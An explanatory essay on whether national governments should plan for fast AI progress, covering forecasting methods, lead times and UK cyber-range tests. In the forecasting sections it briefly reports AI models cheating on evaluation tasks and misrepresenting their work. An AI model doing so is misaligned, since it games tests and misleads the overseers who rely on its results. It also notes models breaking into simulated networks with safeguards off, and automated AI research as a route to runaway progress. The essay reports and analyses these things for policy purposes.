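# Should National Governments Plan for Fast AI Progress?

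## What a conservative assumption about AI speed is, and why it is proposed

Many long-term government plans now depend on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will develop, which nobody knows. One proposal is that a government should prepare for faster progress than its advisers think most likely, because being caught unprepared would do more harm than preparing early. Supporters can call this assumption "conservative" in the engineering sense, meaning that it errs on the side of safety. Critics reply that a government planning this way will spend money on the wrong things and write rules for AI systems that do not exist.

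On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI could outpace human control. Four days earlier, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had come to light. The department, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, took a range of services offline as a precaution. Payments continued, as Pylas (2026) reported in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*.

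AI probably played a part in the attack, though the government's statements vary in how certain they are. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham first said the speed and nature of the attack indicated AI tools, and later in the same answer said "we are confirming" it, while his office said only "suggested". Nobody has explained what the AI did or which agency concluded that it was involved. Burnham also said that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by the MP who had asked the question. That increase is better evidence of a trend than one attack, although some of it may come from victims who have learned to look for AI.

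Burnham was also acting on a letter of 29 November from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests the most advanced AI systems. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quoted its main passages. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right about that, a government cannot wait for clear evidence, because it would then have too little time to respond.

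Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and a plan to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) described frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Neither the measures nor this description establishes what pace of progress a department should plan for.

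### Two opposite meanings of "conservative"

From here on, a conservative assumption means a planning assumption that AI will progress faster than the central forecast. This follows the engineer's use of the word, in which a conservative bridge design allows for heavier lorries than anyone expects, to avoid a collapse. It does not mean a low estimate of AI progress, which a forecaster who wants to avoid exaggeration would call conservative.

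A town building a flood wall can make a conservative assumption about the river. Suppose experts expect the river to peak at three metres above its normal level over the next fifty years, and the town builds a four-metre wall. The town doesn't expect the water to reach four metres, but it pays for the extra metre because wasting some concrete is much less harmful than a flood that could ruin the town centre.

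The flood wall example also shows that "plan for more than you expect" is incomplete until somebody decides how much more. A ten-metre wall would be absurd, and the money for it would have to come from pumps, drains or schools. Engineers can choose a height using decades of river readings, which show how often the water reaches each level. There is no comparable record for AI. The town also knows where the water will come from, whereas a government preparing for AI may spend heavily on protection against the wrong threat.

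The wall example also shows how a planning assumption differs from a forecast. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong, whereas a planning assumption is what an organisation agrees to prepare for, which need not be what it thinks most likely. If the river peaks at three metres, that does not show the four-metre wall was a mistake, because the decision should be judged by whether the wall was worth its price given what the town knew when it built. A minister can therefore accept the central forecast for AI and still plan for faster progress, and a persuasive case for doing so is not evidence that fast progress is likely. Because a slow year cannot refute a planning assumption, the assumption may stay in place after it has stopped being useful unless somebody has the job of reviewing it.

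A scenario is a weaker commitment than either. It describes a possible future, which planners use to test their plans without claiming it will happen.

### Supporters and critics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the case for urgency in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argued that AI and legislation move at incompatible speeds, and that the policies governments were then adopting were at least a year behind the technology. He has a commercial interest in people believing that his company's products are powerful, though he also asks for binding regulation of his own industry.

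The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They think society should start preparing now for the hard decisions that would follow, such as how to handle new weapons and the concentration of political power.

On the other side, some people, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, see AI as a normal technology. They expect it to change society over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to rearrange their work around a new tool. Other critics object to basing policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so a government that plans for AGI may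 be unable to tell whether it has arrived.

### The speed of what?

Part of this disagreement disappears when the speeds of AI capability, adoption and effects are considered separately. Capability is what the best AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Adoption is how widely people use AI, for which tasks, and with how much autonomy. Effects on jobs, health, crime or public finances depend on both, and on many other factors.

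In medicine, AI capabilities could advance years before patients benefit. An AI system might find a promising drug in days, but Amodei estimates that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulatory process. A health department that assumes high capability still has to ask how soon hospitals will use it. Government offices can also be slow to adopt AI. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that British and American civil servants on sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models.

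Attackers don't need a procurement process, a regulator's approval or a staff training scheme, so they can put a new AI capability to harmful use soon after it appears. They may not need a new capability at all. According to Martin, the National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing did not exploit novel weaknesses. A benefits department could therefore reasonably assume that its attackers will adopt AI quickly and its own offices slowly, a difference that a single figure for "the speed of AI" would hide.

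### The argument in four premises

The case for a conservative assumption comes down to four premises:

1. The pace of AI progress is uncertain, and fast progress is a real possibility.
2. Underestimating the pace would cost more than overestimating it.
3. Useful measures have long lead times. (Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work.)
4. Some of those measures are cheap.

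If all four premises hold, a government should start on the slow, cheap measures without waiting for forecasters to agree. This doesn't mean every department should plan everything around fast progress, and each premise can fail.

One premise of the proposal is that the speed and effects of AI progress are deeply uncertain. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the range of outcomes, and AI looks like such a case. Amodei thinks that if present trends last another year or two, the result is likely to be what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote more loosely of a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, while the normal-technology camp doubts that capability alone decides very much. The premise would be false if there were good grounds to rule out fast progress, such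 as a hard limit on computing power. It would also be false if fast progress were certain, since governments could then plan on the forecast without adding a margin. If AI has repeatedly beaten the forecasts, the first step is to improve them, and only then does the question of a margin arise.

The case for a conservative assumption relies on preparation costing much less than the loss it would prevent. Suppose a measure costs *C* whatever happens, and prevents a loss of *L* if progress is fast. If the probability of fast progress is *p*, the measure is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than the break-even probability, *C*/*L*. A £20 million measure that would prevent a £1 billion loss breaks even at 2 per cent, so a minister who thinks fast progress unlikely should still pay for it. If the same measure would prevent only £40 million of damage,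 the break-even probability is 50 per cent, and the decision depends much more on the forecast.

The sum assumes that the measure works. If it has a one-in-four chance of fitting the danger that actually appears, the 2 per cent becomes 8 per cent. The sum also leaves out harm that the measure might do, for instance by keeping a useful medical tool out of hospitals for years. The second premise fails if such harms are large and lasting, or if the damage from a late start is easy to repair. Economists compare the two mistakes by their regret, which is how much worse the action taken turns out to be than the best action for the future that arrived. Under the second premise, doing too little leads to greater regret than doing too much.

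The supporters' best evidence concerns lead times. Amodei points out that four years ago AI models could hardly program at all, that they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies, and that the US Congress can take several years to act on anything. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the same mismatch between the speed of AI and of government was what kept her up at night.

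British experience bears them out. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. Two years later, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie was still urging a Burnham government to deliver it. Martin recalls that in January 2026 the government admitted it could not meet its target of securing all its organisations against known cyber vulnerabilities by 2030. Yet Pylas reported that the head of the National Cyber Security Centre expects AI attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. Burnham's G20 agreement must wait for a leaders' summit in November 2027, and according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he conceded that the world could not wait that long to act.

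Still, a long lead time is a reason to start early only if governments know what to do. Amodei grants that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could see what form the risks would take, so laws written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. His company instead backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. Even in 2026 he wanted rules for "the dangers that are emerging today", with foundations for a faster response later. This is more cautious than his talk of exponentials suggests, and well short of legislating for the fastest case. Early rules also tend to last, which is a reason to act early but an equally good reason to worry about mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

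Fast progress can even be a reason to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, spending more on searching by hand today would achieve little, because AI will soon do far more. They would reserve early work for problems that arrive before AI can help with them, or for opportunities that close early. They also propose agreeing in advance on a trigger, an observable event that sets off a prepared measure. Their example is AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. Such a trigger saves money until the event happens, but it helps only if the event is visible early enough, which de Zoete and Burnikell doubt.

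Planners call a measure "no-regret" if it is worth taking whether AI progress turns out slow or fast. One example is opening a second bank account in case of cyberattacks, which the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to do on 2 December, as Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* A second account costs a household very little and would help just as much in an ordinary banking failure. Repairing known weaknesses in government computers is another no-regret measure, but it is not cheap. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest Budget includes £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, on top of an earlier £200 million.

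The premise would be false if the cheap measures did nothing against the dangers of fast progress and the effective ones were all expensive. Even if it is true, there is a problem, because a no-regret measure needs no assumption about speed. A government that expected slow progress would have the same reason to take it. The conservative assumption matters only for measures that help if progress is fast and are wasted if it is slow, and those are the measures supporters and critics disagree about.

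## Judging how fast AI is progressing

The measures that supporters and critics disagree about are worthwhile only if progress is fast, so a government considering one needs some idea of how likely that is. To estimate the pace of progress, researchers extend the trend in test scores, measure the length of tasks that AI systems can finish, survey experts, run forecasting tournaments and model what happens when AI does AI research. The methods give different results, partly because they measure different things, and each has a known weakness.

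### Extending the trend in test scores

The simplest method is to plot AI systems' scores on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, and extend the line. But scores rarely rise in a straight line. They usually rise slowly from zero, then steeply, and level off as they approach 100 per cent. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) admits that he misread this curve in his own forecasts. Early on, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a later rise from 10 to 20, because each doubles the score. A forecaster who expects 10 per cent to become 12 will greatly underestimate progress.

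A benchmark stops being informative once models score near its maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, found that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release. It also found that test questions leak into training data, so a model may already have seen the answers. The research group Epoch AI deals with the first problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a high rank on the index does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

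### Timing the tasks that AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit with no maximum: the time a task takes a skilled person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified notation, the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

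P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 80 per cent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a twelve-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works unattended. AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so the horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always solved a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

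The British government cites a rise in this measure from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, in 23 months. The measure therefore doubled roughly every three months.

A line through two points depends heavily on the choice of points. Even METR's trend, which is fitted to many models, varies with the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the time horizon doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The government's three-month figure therefore describes the fastest recent period.

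The newest estimate of the doubling time is slightly longer. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal to anyone using it to predict when a trigger will be reached. If the horizon is one working week today, then in a year it will be nearly four weeks with a doubling time of 196 days, ten weeks with 3.6 months and sixteen weeks with three months.

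The doubling time has held up better than the horizons themselves under several kinds of criticism. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for AI a 30-minute task is scarcely harder than a 2-minute one, but a 5-hour task is considerably harder than a 30-minute one. The British calculation starts at 4 minutes, so nearly three of its 7.5 doublings fall in the range where longer tasks are scarcely harder. The pace doesn't depend on those doublings, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. The rise from there to twelve hours a year later is about 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

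*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. However, a systematic timing error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would put the twelve-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time itself could be wrong if stronger testers did the harder tasks, but checking this requires data that METR has not published.

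The measure is weakest for the longest tasks, which are now the ones that matter. In January 2026, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Then GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of the three estimates.

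### Why a time horizon does not measure a whole job

METR gives three reasons why even a perfect measurement would not show an official when AI can do somebody's job. First, its human testers start each task with no more background than a new recruit, whereas an experienced employee already knows the project. Second, the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Third, the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge.

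METR's November tests included some of that harder work. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of them useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training explains part of the gap, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct code or mathematics but may need months to learn whether it chose a good research direction.

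In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He found that, at 80 per cent success, benchmark-based horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the best model of September 2026, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, while his ratios for that date imply about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

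Those ratios are probably exaggerated. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from Epoch's index, not a METR measurement. Staff may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, in which case a person would also struggle to reach an 80 per cent success rate. A fair comparison would need the human success rate on the same tasks.

For planning, whether the gap is closing matters more than its size. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. If performance on real work followed the same curve at one thirty-third of the level, it would lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but it concerns real work, which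 the benchmarks only approximate.

### Asking people for a date

Surveys of experts cover long-range questions that benchmarks cannot, but the experts' answers are unstable. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues reviewed, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, which was 13 years sooner than in a survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164. Part of the 69-year gap between the two milestones is reasonable, since automating labour also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But rewording a question about a single milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

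Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates for the arrival of AGI in the 2030s. The computing models multiply together the growth rates of the inputs to AI development. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that developers were increasing the computation in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and improvements made after training added roughly another factor of three. Together, these gains were equivalent to increasing training computation more than thirtyfold a year. A modeller must also assume how much computation AGI requires to turn that growth into a date, and nobody knows that amount.

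The dates forecast for AGI have not yet arrived, so nobody can say which forecasting method deserves more trust. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to treat the forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war without agreeing on its probability. But they see some predictive value in the inputs, such as trends in computing power and investment.

Participants in forecasting tournaments predict whether smaller events will happen by a deadline, so organisers can score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its LEAP panel such questions about AI. The panel is made up of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

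### How the forecasts have scored

In October 2026 Todd, who sits on that panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The table gives his main results.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
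| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, well above the average: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026; AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October |
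| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

The errors about capability are very large, but they are not independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often predicted something between the old trend and the new one. A wrong guess about the trend leads to a miss on every benchmark question, so the table contains fewer separate failures than it seems to. Forecasters also learn from their errors, and Todd says his predictions became more accurate once he corrected for the trend at the end of 2025. A government that adds a margin to today's forecasts because last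 year's underestimated progress may be correcting an error that forecasters have already fixed.

Forecasters may still underestimate progress after adjusting for a faster trend. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had partly allowed for that trend and was still surprised. When the best measured 50 per cent horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after its predecessor and reached about 12 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week, near the top of her range.

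Forecasters have also greatly overestimated AI progress, especially in predictions about jobs and products. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, on a small scale and with a safety monitor in each car.

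In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which the ledger marks as missed. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI was writing more than 80 per cent of approved code at his company by May 2026. That fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take six to eighteen. The ledger counts four of its five settled forecasts as wrong, but it collects the loudest predictions, so that rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

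AI may soon do much of this forecasting, which could give a government department a respectable forecast in minutes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that the success so far has been on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody knows how well it carries over to conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the stock market. Ministers mostly need conditional forecasts, because they want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy.

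### Will AI speed up its own development?

Extending any trend line means assuming that the future will resemble the past. It might not if AI systems take over the research that improves them. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the standard model. As AI gets better at research, it acts as a larger and faster workforce, which produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. But each further improvement is harder to find, which slows this cycle.

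In the model, whether progress speeds up or fades depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is below 1, improvements get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

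That result assumes that AI does all of the research and that nothing else slows progress. Computing power could be a limit, since researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off the explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, however good the researchers are, and a few tasks that resist automation could delay the rest. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and they think productivity gains are still below the threshold.

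AI already does a good deal of this research, though unevenly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

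AI can take over a growing share of a researcher's work while still needing people to catch its mistakes and do what it cannot. We can't infer from that share alone how much faster a whole company works.

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access. METR concluded that the company's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration. Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help competitors.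 METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times the research labour. Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each, a two- to threefold gain with no extra experiments takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. She did not work on METR's assessment, and she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally put their own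 speed-up at about twelve times, but such self-reports are weak support for her estimate.

A controlled experiment gives a smaller number for a narrower question. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help them speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compares two AI models on a single task, so it leaves out whatever the older model already contributed. Full automation still looks some way off. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could do all of the company's AI research.

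A steady doubling time is a moderate assumption, because automated research could shorten it and a shortage of computing power could lengthen it. The British government's scenarios allow for three capability trajectories.

### From capability to the economy

By October 2026 AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd acknowledges. But GDP growth is an imperfect measure of AI's usefulness, because money spent on building data centres counts towards it whether or not anyone works faster as a result. AI companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues.

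A modest effect on productivity would be hard to see. Suppose AI helps with 5.7 per cent of work tasks, the share Todd gives for the end of 2025, and that each of those tasks takes a fifth less time. The total saving is about 1.1 per cent of working time, which ordinary fluctuations in productivity could easily hide over two or three years. The lack of a visible effect is therefore poor evidence that AI is useless at work, although it does rule out that AI has already transformed it.

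Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities more than its economic effects. Their forecasts for mathematics were decades too late, while those for revenue and the share of work done with AI were moderately low. Most forecasters were right about GDP and employment, and the boldest predictions overestimated the effect on jobs. It was easy to predict no large effect over so short a period, so their accuracy on GDP and employment is weak evidence about the next ten years. Still, a finance ministry has less reason than a cyber-defence agency to plan around unexpectedly fast progress on benchmarks, because tax revenue depends on what millions of employers do with AI.

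## Estimating the cost of assuming too little progress

A government that underestimates AI progress prepares late. The harm depends on how long the preparations take. A regulator that can issue guidance in a week loses little by waiting, while a ministry that needs years to replace its computers may lose a great deal.

### How a late start becomes a loss

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a ministry expects AI capable of breaking into its computers to arrive in 2032. New computers take three years to install, so the ministry plans to begin in 2029. The AI then arrives in 2029, just as the work begins, and the ministry has no adequate defence until 2032. In general, if a government starts at time *s* on a measure with lead time *T*, and the danger arrives at time *a*, the unprotected period is

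*s* + *T* − *a*

whenever that is more than zero. In this case it is 2029 + 3 − 2029, or three years.

With a perfect forecast, the ministry would have started at once, in 2027, finished in 2030, and gone unprotected for one year instead of three. The bad forecast therefore added two years. Until the new computers work, the ministry has to improvise, for instance by switching off services or borrowing staff from other offices.

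Real lead times are often longer than three years. Britain's Online Safety Act took four and a half years from a white paper in April 2019 to royal assent in October 2023, and its first duties on companies became enforceable in March 2025. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force in August 2024, and most of its obligations were due later. Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency, as when Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. Most of the usual delay comes from consultation and bargaining, which a government can skip if it accepts the risk of a worse law.

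The electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that a data centre takes two to three years to build, but new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight. If a country decides in 2027 to host much more computing power and needs a new line for it, the line may not be ready until between 2031 and 2035.

The National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, found in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that a third of the government's cyber security roles were vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. This is the most useful figure for recruitment, though it measures a shortage rather than how long hiring takes. A ministry that wants to double its security team would first have to fill its existing posts.

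Replacing old computer systems can take the longest. In 2022 the British government gave itself until 2030 to repair the known weaknesses in its computers, and even eight years will not be enough. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, gives a rough idea of how long such work can take. Ministers announced it in 2010 and meant to finish introducing it by 2017, but the deadline for moving the last claimants off the old benefits later became 2026. Much of that delay came from redesigning the benefits, so replacing a computer system alone should be quicker.

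The official warnings about AI-assisted attacks came very late compared with these lead times. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, announced that AI would transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as Martin recalled in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came five months later. If the department had begun replacing its systems on the day of the warning, most of the work would still have been unfinished when the attack came.

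### How quickly AI learned to break into a protected network

A test by the AI Security Institute suggests that even a well-informed agency may get little notice of a new capability. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for AI models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published the results from the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

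Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in The Last Ones but planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way through. The three models it tested, all from OpenAI, worked without human help.

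| Model | Launched (2026) | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. The company's models therefore went from failing every time to succeeding every time within about two months, less than half the time the institute took to build the test. De Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of a slowdown, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

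The models' underlying skills probably improved less abruptly than their results. To solve a range, a model must complete many steps in sequence, so a modest gain in reliability at each step greatly raises its chance of success. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 80 per cent of the time, it will complete about 1 attack in 100. At 99 per cent per step, it will complete 82 in 100. This calculation ignores the fact that real models can retry a failed step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation using real software and hardware, found a smaller improvement between the same two models. Success on hard challenges rose from 17 to 39 per cent, and neither model solved any in the most difficult class. But real intrusions also require a sequence of steps, so defenders should expect some dangerous capabilities to appear suddenly even when the skills behind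 them improve gradually.

The test conditions limit what the result implies about real networks, and most of them made the task easier. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse much of this work. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The effect of other conditions is harder to judge. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. Thesis9 adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, in which case the jump was smaller than it looks.

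At $168 per break-in, cost would not stop many criminals. But they would first have to get around OpenAI's safeguards, obtain approved access by deception, or wait for a comparable model without restrictions. The safeguards therefore give defenders some extra time, although nobody knows how much. The National Cyber Security Centre did not treat that time as a reason to wait, and published a response titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

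### What is known about the attack on the pensions ministry

The government has published far less about the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Pylas reported that the department detected it on the night of 26 November and later described it as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems. The department closed its websites for the state pension, Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. This prevented 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants from reaching the online accounts they use to manage their claims, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

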